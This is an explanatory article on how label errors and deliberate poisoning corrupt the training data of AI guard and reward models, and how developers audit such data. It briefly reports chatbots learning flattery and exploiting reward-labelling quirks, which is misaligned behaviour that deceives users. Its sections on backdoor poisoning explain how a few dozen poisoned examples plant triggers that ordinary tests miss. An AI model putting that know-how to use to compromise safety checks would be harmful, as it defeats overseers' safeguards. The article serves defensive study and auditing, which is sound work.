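# Corrupted training data in AI safety classifiers and how to audit it

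## Safety classifiers, their training data and who can change it

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that judges the inputs or outputs of another model. Companies that run chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT use two common kinds. A guard model flags or blocks harmful requests or answers while people use the product. A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot, so the public never deals with it directly.

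Guard models and reward models both learn from labelled examples. For a guard model, an example is a piece of text labelled "harmful" or "harmless". For a reward model, it is a pair of answers with a label showing which is better. A training program adjusts the classifier until its outputs agree with the labels, but it cannot check whether the labels are right. A corrupted example teaches the classifier the wrong lesson, whether by accident or by design. For instance, a request for a nerve-agent recipe might be labelled "harmless". Anyone looking for such examples first has to know how the data was produced and who was involved.

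### How developers build a guard model

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published a fairly full account of one pipeline. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes guard models that protect Claude against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. The guard models cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The work starts with a written policy, which Anthropic calls a constitution, that lists permitted and forbidden content in plain language. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The chemical-weapons version of the constitution also has a long list of topics to treat as harmless, including creating a bomb and making a fake ID, because this classifier is meant to catch only chemical-weapons content. A label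 is right or wrong only relative to the policy, so an auditor who found a bomb request labeled "harmless" in this data set would not have found an error.

The developers then assemble the training examples, most of which are synthetic. A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse writes requests across the constitution's categories, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model filters out any refusals. The developers create variants of this material by translating it, paraphrasing it and rewriting it in the style of known jailbreaks. They can also ask a model to invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Finally, they add ordinary harmless queries from outside contractors. The creation of variants deserves an auditor's attention because a mistake in one original can reappear in every variant.

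Labelling takes almost no work in this scheme, because a text that the model wrote to fit a forbidden category counts as harmful and nobody has to read it. That works as long as the model follows its prompt. Sharma and colleagues warn that refusals and off-topic text in the synthetic data can make the classifier worse. They ran into the problem themselves when the supposedly benign examples from their automated attack generator were so close to the forbidden categories that they made the training data noisier. The team left that whole source out of the later chemical-weapons classifiers.

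The developers then fine-tune an existing language model by continuing its training on the labelled examples. In the original system, one classifier checked the request and another scored the answer after every token (a word or fragment of a word), so that the system could cut off a harmful answer partway through. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced this pair with a single classifier that judges the answer together with the request. They also added a first screen that takes very little compute, a "probe" that works on the chatbot's internal activations. They trained the probe on labels produced by another constitutional classifier. Labels taken straight from the synthetic pipeline worked about as well, but the choice matters for an audit because a classifier trained on another classifier's labels can learn its mistakes even if every label in the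 original data is correct.

Two open data sets got their examples and labels in other ways. WildGuardMix, which Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) introduced in *WildGuard*, has 86,759 training items. Most are synthetic, and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, did much of the writing and labelling. To check GPT-4's labels, the team had people annotate a sample of 500 items. The human labels matched GPT-4's on 92% of the labels for harmful prompts, 82% for harmful answers and 95% for refusals. The team also added 9,491 items written by human annotators for existing data sets, without a fresh audit. Another 1,888 items were real user prompts with labels from OpenAI's automatic moderation service.

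Aegis 2.0 relies much more on human annotators. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes 34,248 samples labelled by 12 annotators, with at least three judgements per sample and a majority vote to settle the label. The annotators agreed with one another about 74% of the time, and a quality team audited 10–15% of each batch. Because the annotators judged whole conversations, a jury of three language models then classified the chatbot's answer in each unsafe conversation as either harmful or a proper refusal. The developers chose the jury's members and prompts by how well their verdicts matched those of WildGuard, the guard model trained on WildGuardMix. The labels in Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix are therefore not fully independent.

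### The threshold and the two error rates

A trained guard model gives each input a score, and someone has to set the threshold at which the system blocks it. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful inputs that the model fails to flag. If it flags 950 of 1,000 harmful requests, the rate is 5%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. If it flags 50 of 10,000 harmless requests, the rate is 0.5%. Lowering the threshold reduces the false-negative rate but raises the false-positive rate.

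Small false-positive rates matter because nearly all traffic is harmless. Anthropic's first prototype, which the developers tuned for robustness, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. At that rate, a service with a million harmless requests a day would refuse 440,000 of them. For the later version, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit was a rise of no more than half a percentage point on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. The resulting system added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, equivalent to 3,800 more refusals per million. In the same round of tests, the share of synthetic jailbreaks that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. Cunningham and colleagues later reduced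 the flag rate on live traffic to 0.05%, or 500 per million. Their first-stage probe can flag far more, about 5.5% of traffic, because it refuses nothing itself and only passes conversations on to a stronger classifier.

Averages like these can hide large differences between types of input. The same chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of much harder scientific questions. Corrupted training examples tend to cause errors on a narrow range of inputs, so a classifier can perform well overall and still fail on those inputs.

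### How developers train a reward model

Reward models learn from comparisons. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. The rater may be a person or, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes, a carefully prompted language model. The usual reward model gives each answer a single number, and according to *Open Rubric System* (2026) this is still the standard for training chatbots on human preferences. Newer designs write out a rationale or score an answer against a list of criteria. A single number is harder to audit because it comes with no reasons.

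Write r(chosen) for the score of the answer that the rater preferred and r(rejected) for the score of the other. Training makes the following quantity, the preference loss, as small as possible across all the pairs:

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the loss from the Bradley–Terry model, an older statistical model of choice in which the probability that a rater prefers the first answer to the second is σ(first answer's score − second answer's score).

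Suppose a reward model scores a good answer 2 and a poor one 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model assigns a 73% probability to the good answer being preferred. If the label also marks the good answer as preferred, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If someone has swapped the label, the difference becomes −1, σ(−1) is about 0.27, and the loss rises to about 1.31.

Training depends more on the slope of the loss than on its size. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), in a passage on reward models, gives the slope with respect to the score gap as the predicted probability minus the label. With the correct label (1), the slope is 0.73 − 1 = −0.27, so training widens the gap. With the swapped label (0), it is 0.73, so training narrows the gap. The slope is 2.7 times as large with the wrong label as with the right one. If the gap were 3, it would be 20 times as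 large, so labeling errors on clear-cut pairs move the model most.

A single mislabeled pair does little harm to a reward model when many similar pairs are labeled correctly. If 99 of 100 near-identical pairs carry the right label, the model learns to predict that the good answer will be preferred 99% of the time. Wrong labels do more harm when they concern something that few other examples cover, because there are too few correct labels to offset them.

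### Why an error in a reward model spreads

A developer can usually remove an error in a guard model by replacing the classifier, unless another classifier has learned from its verdicts, as Anthropic's probe learned from those of an earlier one. Errors in a reward model can always spread, because its scores are used to train another model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the chatbot writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated responses more likely. Over many rounds, the chatbot moves towards whatever scores well, including anything that scores well by mistake. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already warned that models trained this way have an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling. Deleting the reward model afterwards does not remove the behaviour the chatbot has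 learned.

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces much of the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the data sets that the company audited, this reward tended to score answers that mentioned the creatures above answers to the same problem that did not. The Nerdy setting produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. As the habit grew under the Nerdy setting, it grew by nearly the same proportion in test answers without that setting, and answers containing the creatures then entered the training data of later models. GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause. The goblins were harmless, but the effects of a reward that slightly favoured unsafe advice could spread in the same way and might be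 harder to notice than an odd word.

### Who and what can alter the data

A label error is a corrupted example whose label is wrong by mistake. Poisoning is the deliberate addition or alteration of training examples to change what a model learns. A mistake and an act of poisoning can produce the same training example, which has the same effect on training either way. One aim of poisoning is to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. A guard model with a backdoor could catch harmful requests at its usual rate but let through those that contain the trigger, and tests without the trigger would not reveal the backdoor.

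For an auditor, honest mistakes and deliberate poisoning differ mostly in the pattern to expect. Honest mistakes should cluster where the policy is vague or the text is hard to judge. Someone who poisons data picks examples that serve a purpose, and may also pick ones that look ordinary. Both honest mistakes and poisoned examples can enter through any of the routes that bring data into a classifier.

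Annotators are the most obvious source of corrupted labels. They get tired, misread the policy or disagree about it, and a hostile one could mislabel on purpose. Collecting three judgements per item and taking a majority vote, as in Aegis 2.0, protects against one annotator's wrong labels, whether accidental or deliberate, but not against a misunderstanding that two of the three share.

Models that write or label examples make more uniform mistakes. For *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) had a large model write out the reasoning behind existing safety labels. They read 100 of the results by hand and found frequent repetition, rambling and open references to the answer the model was supposed to be arguing for. They needed several rounds of filtering and rewriting to get usable data. These flaws were accidental, but someone who could change the generating model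 or its prompts could plant errors at the same scale, and no annotator would see the text before training.

Faults in a public data set can spread to the data sets and models built on it. WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0 both take prompts from HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released, and Sreedhar and colleagues trained guard models on each of the two. A bad example in the original data set can thus reach several classifiers whose developers have never been in contact. Developers who train on the later data sets often cannot tell who contributed which examples.

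Training on user feedback went wrong in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company began to withdraw it three days later. The update added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The users had done nothing wrong, since people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. But anyone with an account can click, so an organised group could in principle use clicks to influence training deliberately.

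Updates made in response to new attacks are a less obvious route into the training data. Anthropic has said that it could update its classifiers when monitoring finds a weakness, and there is good reason to do so quickly. Such an update uses text that attackers wrote. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe only on exchanges from people whose attacks had never been used to train classifiers, which implies that other people's attacks had been. Those people were invited testers, but if a developer trains on real attacks in the same way, outsiders gain some influence over the next version of the classifier. Updating quickly also makes mislabelled examples more likely.

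The last route is through staff, who can change labels, filters or training code directly. Fortune (2024) reported that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, had dismissed an intern for allegedly "maliciously" interfering with the training of its AI models. The allegation concerned model training in general, but a person with that kind of access to a classifier's data would face fewer checks than an outsider. Staff also corrupt data by accident. For example, a misconfigured filter can remove or relabel thousands of examples at once.

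### A running example

A hypothetical guard model is trained on 33,000 examples, of which 32, or about 0.1%, are corrupted. The size is realistic, since Aegis 2.0 has 32,264 training samples excluding its test set. All 32 corrupted examples are harmful requests of one kind, labeled "harmless". The developer does not know how many there are, which they are, or whether they came from a tired annotator, an error by the generating model or a saboteur.

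An ordinary test might not reveal the corruption. For example, a developer might test the guard model on 2,000 harmful requests, of which a clean version would miss 100, a false-negative rate of 5%. If only ten of the 2,000 are the kind that the corrupted examples concern, and the corrupted version misses all ten while the clean version would have caught them, the rate rises to 5.5%. That difference could easily be chance.

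Real data would also contain disputable labels. If they were as common as among GPT-4's labels for harmful prompts in the WildGuardMix audit, they would make up 8% of the labels, or 2,640, and most would have nothing to do with the failure that the developer cares about. Collecting more data may not help either. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the success of a backdoor depends mainly on the number of bad examples and much less on their share of the data. Another 33,000 clean examples would cut that share to 0.05% without removing any of the 32 bad ones.

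## How much harm a few bad examples can do

Adding clean data to the running example would lower the share of corrupted examples but leave their number at 32. That helps only if harm depends on their share of the data. If it depends on their number, the extra data just makes them harder to find by random checks. A rule such as "up to 1% of labels can be wrong" makes sense only if harm depends on the share.

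The evidence is mixed, but the harm from a hidden behaviour tied to a rare feature usually depends on the number of bad examples, while the harm from random mistakes spread over ordinary inputs depends on their share of the training data.

### Language models

The largest test is in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues. They trained language models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They normally used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text.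 They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. The team judged success by how much perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, rose when the trigger appeared. A rise of 50 meant visibly broken text, and by the end of training the rise exceeded 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so a 22-fold fall in share made no real difference.

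Developers usually build guard models by fine-tuning, which Souly and colleagues also tested. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot from Meta, on data that taught it to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The clean data ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

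In another experiment, the backdoor made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text alone slowly weakened it. The speed varied between set-ups, and the team tested too few to explain why. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned data before it learns the behaviour. That would fit the main result, since mixing in clean examples does not reduce the number of those steps.

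The figure of 250 examples cannot be relied on for other behaviours. *SilentCall* (2026), which studied models that operate software tools, also found that the outcome depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their proportion, but no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750, even when these made up 49% of the data. Souly and colleagues studied only a few simple behaviours and did not test whether backdoors from early training survive the safety training that commercial chatbots later receive. Their largest model was also small by current standards.

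### Guard models and reward models

The results for guard models are consistent with this. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that a few dozen corrupted examples could give a guard model a backdoor whether it trained on about 8,000 examples or 33,000, often with little loss on robustness tests. They ran each setting three times, except on one of Anthropic's own classifiers, where they ran it once. The robustness tests used fixed sets of attacks, so human testers who adapt as they go might have noticed a weakness that the tests missed. Bowers and colleagues were considering an attack by an insider, and suggest limiting which staff can access the training data.

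In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that corrupting about 1% of a guard model's training data could make it misclassify nearly all inputs of a chosen kind, either by flagging harmless requests or by missing harmful ones. The training set had 6,000 examples, so at most 60 were corrupted. That is a larger share than the 0.1% in the running example, but a similar number, a few dozen. Because the experiment used only one size of training set, it cannot separate the effect of the number of corrupted examples from the effect of their share.

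The harm to a reward model depends heavily on which labels are wrong. *SAFER* (2025) reports that flipping 0.5% to 5% of preference labels could weaken a reward model's scoring of safety while barely changing its scoring of ordinary chat. *BadJudge* (2025) studies a related kind of classifier, language models trained to grade answers, and reports that corrupting 1% of the training data could triple the score of one favoured party.

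Random errors do far less harm. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels of randomly picked pairs. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped for DeBERTa, a small language model, and 33% for the larger Gemma-2-2B. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar tolerance on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Accuracy fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when a quarter of the training labels were replaced by random ones, and to 75.7% when half were. Accuracy fell least on the safety questions.

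Correct labels on similar pairs offset most random label flips, but not flips concentrated on one kind of pair. Safety scoring held up under heavy random noise in one study but failed in the other after a few per cent of labels were selectively flipped. A developer who tests a reward model by flipping labels at random will therefore get a reassuring result but learn little about the effect of concentrated errors.

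The loss in a model's overall quality also depends on the share of its training data that is corrupted. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text of language models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The loss was roughly C·ε^a, where ε is the corrupted share and C and a are constants fitted to the data. Halving the share would halve the damage if a were 1 and cut it to a quarter if a were 2. Halder and colleagues prove that a should normally be 2 when the model responds smoothly to the corruption, but the values they measured were not whole numbers and changed with the size of the model and the length of training. Adding clean data therefore reduces this kind of damage, but nobody can yet predict by how much.

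### Why the number can decide

We can see where the difference comes from in ridge regression, a small model that can be solved by hand. It fits a formula to data by minimizing the squared errors plus a penalty on large coefficients.

Suppose that a guard model gives harmful text a positive score and harmless text a negative one. Plenty of clean data hold the score of a certain kind of harmful request at +1. Now k corrupted examples of the same kind arrive with the label −1, "harmless", and all of them share a rare feature that the clean data lack. Let w be the amount that the model adds to the score when the feature is present, so that the score with the feature is 1 + w. Training chooses the w that makes this sum smallest:

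k(1 + w − (−1))² + λw²

The first part is the squared error on the k corrupted examples, and the second is the penalty for using the feature at all, with λ setting its strength. At the minimum the slope is zero, so 2k(w + 2) + 2λw = 0, which gives w = −2k/(λ + k). The score of a harmful request with the feature is then

1 + w = (λ − k)/(λ + k)

The score reaches zero when k equals λ and is negative for any larger k. If λ is 10, five corrupted examples lower the score from 1 to 0.33, ten lower it to 0, and the 32 in the running example lower it to −0.52, so the guard model lets the request through. The score does not depend on the size of the dataset. A clean example without the feature has the same error whatever w is, so adding more such examples does not change w.

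Share matters instead if λ grows with the dataset. This happens, for example, when a developer averages the squared errors over all n examples, rather than adding them up, and keeps a fixed penalty μ. Multiplying everything by n shows that λ is now μn, and the score becomes

(μ − k/n)/(μ + k/n)

which depends only on the share k/n. With μ at 0.001 and 33,000 examples, λ is 33, and the 32 corrupted examples leave the score just above zero, at 0.02. Another 33,000 clean examples raise λ to 66 and the score to 0.35. With λ fixed at 10, the same extra data would have left the score at −0.52.

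The corrupted share of the dataset also matters when the feature is not rare. Suppose m clean harmful examples contain the feature and are labelled correctly. Each adds w² to the sum, the same as one more unit of penalty, so λ becomes λ + m. If a fixed percentage of clean examples contain the feature, m grows with the dataset, and adding clean data dilutes the effect of the corrupted examples. In the case with λ at 10 and 32 corrupted examples, 23 correctly labelled harmful examples with the feature would bring the score back above zero. To add them deliberately, the developer would have to know what the feature was, and finding that out is most of the work of an audit.

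*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) solves a fuller model in which clean data vary a little in every direction, including that of the trigger. In the linear version, the attack's success depends jointly on the share of corrupted examples and the strength of the trigger, as expected from the argument about m. When the model can learn a feature of its own, as real neural networks do, a much smaller share is enough for a trigger of the same strength. Risk estimates based on linear models, including the ridge example, may therefore be too low. In both versions, accuracy on clean inputs changes only with the square of the corrupted share, so at a share of 0.1% there is almost nothing for an ordinary accuracy test to detect.

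In a real guard model, λ stands for everything that holds the model near its starting point, including explicit penalties and short training runs, so nobody can look up its value. The ridge example explains how a fixed number of examples can be enough, but it doesn't predict that number.

### When clean data makes things worse

In the ridge example, clean data without the rare feature is at worst useless. But in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where such data strengthened the effect of poisoned data. The title refers to homeopaths' mistaken belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

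Their simplest case is a small network that reads handwritten digits. After normal training, the researchers fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch in one corner and the wrong label, 7. The fine-tuning data also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The network learned to label images of 0 to 4 with the patch as 7. The researchers also tested whether the patch had the same effect on images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which had never had the patch in training. It mostly did not, and the network labelled 9.8% of these images as 7.

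The team then added 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4, without the patch, and the figure rose to 60.5%. Without the patch, the network called at most 0.3% of test digits a 7. In a control run, 9,000 extra images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 lowered the figure to 6.2%, which ruled out the amount of data as the cause. These results are averages over 20 runs, which makes this one of the better-replicated findings in the area.

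Clarke and colleagues explain it as a problem of telling two causes apart. In the poisoned images, the patch always appears with a digit from 0 to 4, so the network can fit the wrong labels by treating all such digits as 7s and mostly ignoring the patch. Clean images of 0 to 4 contradict that rule and leave the patch as the only thing that predicts the label 7, so the network learns to rely on it, even on digits that never carried it in training. Extra images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 don't help separate the two causes.

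They put the argument into a ridge regression with one feature for the task (here, the type of digit) and one for the trigger (the patch). The fraction of the poisoned behaviour that the model attaches to the trigger is

L = 1/(1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

where p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. The constants a and c are the penalties on the task feature and the trigger feature, and c is much the larger because a trigger is usually a small part of the input. The last quantity, q, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones apart from the trigger, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same task).

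Clarke and colleagues plot the formula with illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76. If q is 0, clean data has no effect. As n grows, L approaches p/(p + c). This has the same form as the result in the simpler ridge example, where k corrupted examples move the score a fraction k/(k + λ) of the way from +1 to −1. The ridge example assumes that clean data keeps the score of ordinary harmful requests at +1, while the formula for L covers the case where there is too little clean data to do so.

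A language model behaved in much the same way. Clarke and colleagues told one copy of Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers. Every prompt mentioned the name Michael, and the 5,000 lists it produced contained no German. A second copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists to the training data, it answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. When they replaced the ordinary lists with general instructions, the rate fell back to zero, as the formula predicts for a q near 0.

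Earlier experiments had found clean data to be either neutral, as in the work of Souly and colleagues, or protective. For the protective effect, Clarke and colleagues cite Rando and Tramèr (2023), who failed to give a chatbot a backdoor that worked on every prompt when they corrupted less than about 5% of its preference data. So the effect of clean data depends on what it contains and how it relates to the bad examples. A developer who checks each supplier's data separately could therefore miss a batch that does nothing noticeable when a classifier trains on it alone, but produces a backdoor when combined with a larger set of similar, clean examples. Reading the batch might not help either, since nobody would see anything wrong with a list of numbers.

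No one knows how often this happens outside the laboratory. Apart from the digit network, Clarke and colleagues used two small language models and data built for the purpose, and they did not test any guard models. Their formula also does not explain why, in some runs, enough poisoned examples worked without any clean data.

### Damage without a single wrong label

A guard model can also break without an attacker or a labelling mistake. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 random examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. A company might do something similar to adapt a guard model to its business. They then gave each model 20 harmful prompts and searched the replies for keywords that indicated refusal or compliance. They counted replies that fitted neither as ambiguous.

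| Guard model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Ambiguous before | Ambiguous after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0-2B (IBM) | 85% | 0% | 15% | 100% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 65% | 90% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B (Meta) | 5% | 15% | 90% | 75% |

Granite Guardian stopped working and produced off-topic, incoherent text. The other two rows need more caution. With 20 prompts, each prompt is worth five percentage points, so LlamaGuard's apparent improvement comes from two replies. LlamaGuard had also refused only one prompt in 20 before any fine-tuning. It is designed to return a verdict on a text, and searching for refusal wording probably misses most verdicts.

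A separate test of WildGuard is more informative. Across four public sets of harmful prompts, the share of attacks that succeeded, as judged by LlamaGuard-3-8B, rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after the fine-tuning, with an increase on every set. Success rose from 10% to 40% for malware and hacking but fell from 10% to 0% for fraud. These category results are less well supported than the overall rise, because they move in steps of about six or ten points, which implies 10 to 16 prompts per category. The paper reports no repeat runs.

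Hossain and colleagues examined the models' internal activations to find a cause. In the original Granite Guardian, harmful and harmless prompts produced clearly different activations. After fine-tuning, the distance between the two groups had fallen from 12.19 to zero, and 77% of the change in activations lay along the few directions that had separated them. The researchers hypothesize that a guard model represents the difference between harmful and harmless in a small number of directions, and that training on an unrelated task easily overwrites them. Three models are too few to establish that, but the remedy the researchers tried supports it. They fine-tuned again on the same data with a penalty for movement along those directions, which works like λ in the ridge example. Granite Guardian then refused 75% of the prompts, and the success rate of attacks on WildGuard fell to 3.6%, lower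 than before any fine-tuning.

An auditor could read all 2,000 Alpaca examples without finding one to correct, because the damage came from what the data left out. Auditors can detect this kind of damage only by testing the guard model itself before and after each round of training.

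## First checks: records, random sampling and relabelling

In the running example, 32 of the developer's 33,000 training examples are corrupted, and the developer doesn't know which. Before anyone reads any examples, the developer has to decide which data and which training run the audit covers.

### Records

Developers often change training data by adding examples after new attacks, removing duplicates, rerunning filters and correcting labels. If the files have changed since the classifier was trained, auditors may search for examples that are no longer there, or approve data that the classifier was never trained on. They therefore start by freezing a copy of the exact data set that produced the classifier and computing its cryptographic hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one label. A matching hash proves only that the file hasn't changed since the hash was computed,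 and the file may already have contained the bad examples by then.

Four other records matter as much as the frozen copy, and a developer can rarely reconstruct them afterwards.

| Record | What auditors cannot do without it |
|---|---|
| Frozen version of the data set | Trace a failure to the examples the classifier actually saw, or retrain on exactly the same data minus the suspects |
| Source and labeller of each example | Find the other examples from the same annotator, supplier or generating model once one bad example turns up |
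| Log of changes, including deletions | Establish who changed a label and when, or notice that a filter removed a whole kind of example |
| Training settings | Tell whether a retrained classifier behaves differently because examples are missing or because a setting changed |
| Checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) | See when a failure first appeared, or use the attribution methods that need intermediate copies |

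Each example needs its own source record. In a pipeline like Anthropic's, which translates and paraphrases its own synthetic text, every variant needs a pointer to its original so that an auditor who finds one bad translation can find the others. Where several annotators vote, as in Aegis 2.0, the developer should keep the individual votes as well as the majority label. An auditor can then easily spot an annotator whom the others repeatedly outvote on a single topic, which the final labels alone wouldn't reveal. The record should also include the version of the policy that applied, because a later policy change may make a correct label wrong.

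People who can edit the training data should not be able to edit the log of changes, since anyone who can edit both can add a corrupted example and delete the record of it.

Software for much of this exists. *Safactory* (2025), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a platform for training AI agents that stores data in versions and tracks lineage, meaning where each item came from and what has happened to it since. But software can't recover what an outside supplier never recorded. A developer who trains on a public data set may be able to note only its name, version and download date.

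### Random review

The cheapest way to look for corrupted examples is to read some at random and check each label against the policy. If reviewers read n of N examples, any particular bad example has a chance of n/N of being among them. With K bad examples, the chance of finding at least one is roughly

1 − (1 − n/N)^K

In the running example, a reviewer who reads 500 of the 33,000 examples has a 1.5% chance of seeing any given bad one. The chance of missing all 32 bad examples is about 0.985 to the power of 32, or 61%, so the chance of finding at least one is 39%.

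That assumes reviewers recognise every bad example they read, which is optimistic given how often the Aegis 2.0 annotators disagreed. If reviewers recognise only half, n/N in the formula becomes n/2N, and they have to read twice as many examples for the same chance of success.

| Examples read | Chance of finding at least one, if reviewers recognise all | If they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39% | 22% |
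| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 2,950 | 95% | 77% |
| 5,900 | over 99% | 95% |

A developer can measure the recognition rate by mixing examples with known errors into the set under review and counting how many the reviewers catch. It also helps if reviewers choose their own label before they see the existing one.

A random sample with no errors is weak evidence that the full data set is clean. If nearly 200 of 33,000 examples were bad, a random sample of 500 would still have a 5% chance of containing none of them. A few dozen bad examples can be enough for a backdoor, so a clean sample of 500 does almost nothing to rule one out. Even if reviewers find one bad example, random sampling may not find the rest. To have a 95% chance of reading all 32 bad examples, they would have to read all but about 50 of the 33,000.

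Good records reduce the number of examples a developer needs to read. A developer who is worried about harmful requests that the guard model lets through needs to check only the examples labelled "harmless". If those are half of the data, reading 500 gives a 63% chance of finding at least one of the 32 corrupted examples, and reading about 1,475 gives a 95% chance. If all 32 came from one annotator who labelled 1,500 examples, reading 134 of that annotator's examples would also give a 95% chance. The developer does not know which annotator to suspect, but if 22 annotators each labelled 1,500 examples, reading 134 from each comes to about 2,950. A purely random sample would need the same amount of reading but would not guarantee that every annotator is checked equally.

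### Relabelling the whole data set

Language models can read all 33,000 examples, so a developer can have them relabel everything and send only the hard cases to people. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* for GuardZoo, a collection of 32,460 conversations drawn from nine safety data sets, including parts of Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix. Three models from different companies (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku) each decided whether a conversation was safe and, if not, which of 15 categories it violated. The team accepted the models' answer for the 20,133 conversations on which all three agreed completely, and human annotators decided the other 12,327 (38%).

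The annotators were a stable group of 20 to 30 people who had trained on the categories and passed an exam. The researchers read a first batch of 200 conversations themselves, and the team then checked random samples of new work every day.

At that rate, the developer in the running example would need about 12,500 human decisions, more than four times the 2,950 readings that give a 95% chance of finding one bad example by random sampling. A guard model that only separates harmful from harmless would need fewer, because some of GuardZoo's disputes were only about the category. But relabelling gives every example a new label that doesn't depend on the old one, so it removes planted labels even if nobody notices them. The developer should still keep the old labels, because the pattern of the wrong ones may be the only evidence of where they came from.

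The weak point is the 20,133 conversations that no person judged. If each model were wrong about 10% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on only 0.1% of conversations, and about 28 of the accepted labels would be wrong. But models that learned from similar text tend to make similar mistakes, so the true number is probably higher. Mo and colleagues give no error rate for the labels on which the models agreed. An auditor who follows their procedure should have people label a random sample of the unanimous cases.

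### What relabelling studies have found

Using a single model is cheaper but riskier. Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025), in *Protect*, describe guard models that their company, FutureAGI, built for business customers. They found that many of the original labels in the public and private data sets they had collected seemed to be based on keywords rather than on what the text meant. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to reason about each item and propose a label. Its label differed from the original for 20.9% of 48,218 text items and 20.3% of 17,004 images. The researchers checked only samples of the proposed changes.

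The direction of these changes matters more than their number. Of the 10,079 changes to text labels, 9,738 went from unsafe to safe and only 341 from safe to unsafe. An auditor looking for harmful text mislabelled as harmless could read those 341 in a day or two. But each mistake among the other 9,738 adds a harmful example labelled harmless. If only 1% were mistakes, relabelling would have added 97 corrupted examples, three times as many as in the running example. The team was more cautious with images and kept every original "unsafe" label, even when the model's label differed.

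In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard for changing a label. In their system, one language model argues that a chatbot's answer breaks a written policy, a second defends the answer, and a third scores the debate. The team compared the system's verdicts with the labels on samples from public safety test sets. Where a verdict and a label differed, three people reviewed the case, and the team changed the label only if all three agreed with the verdict.

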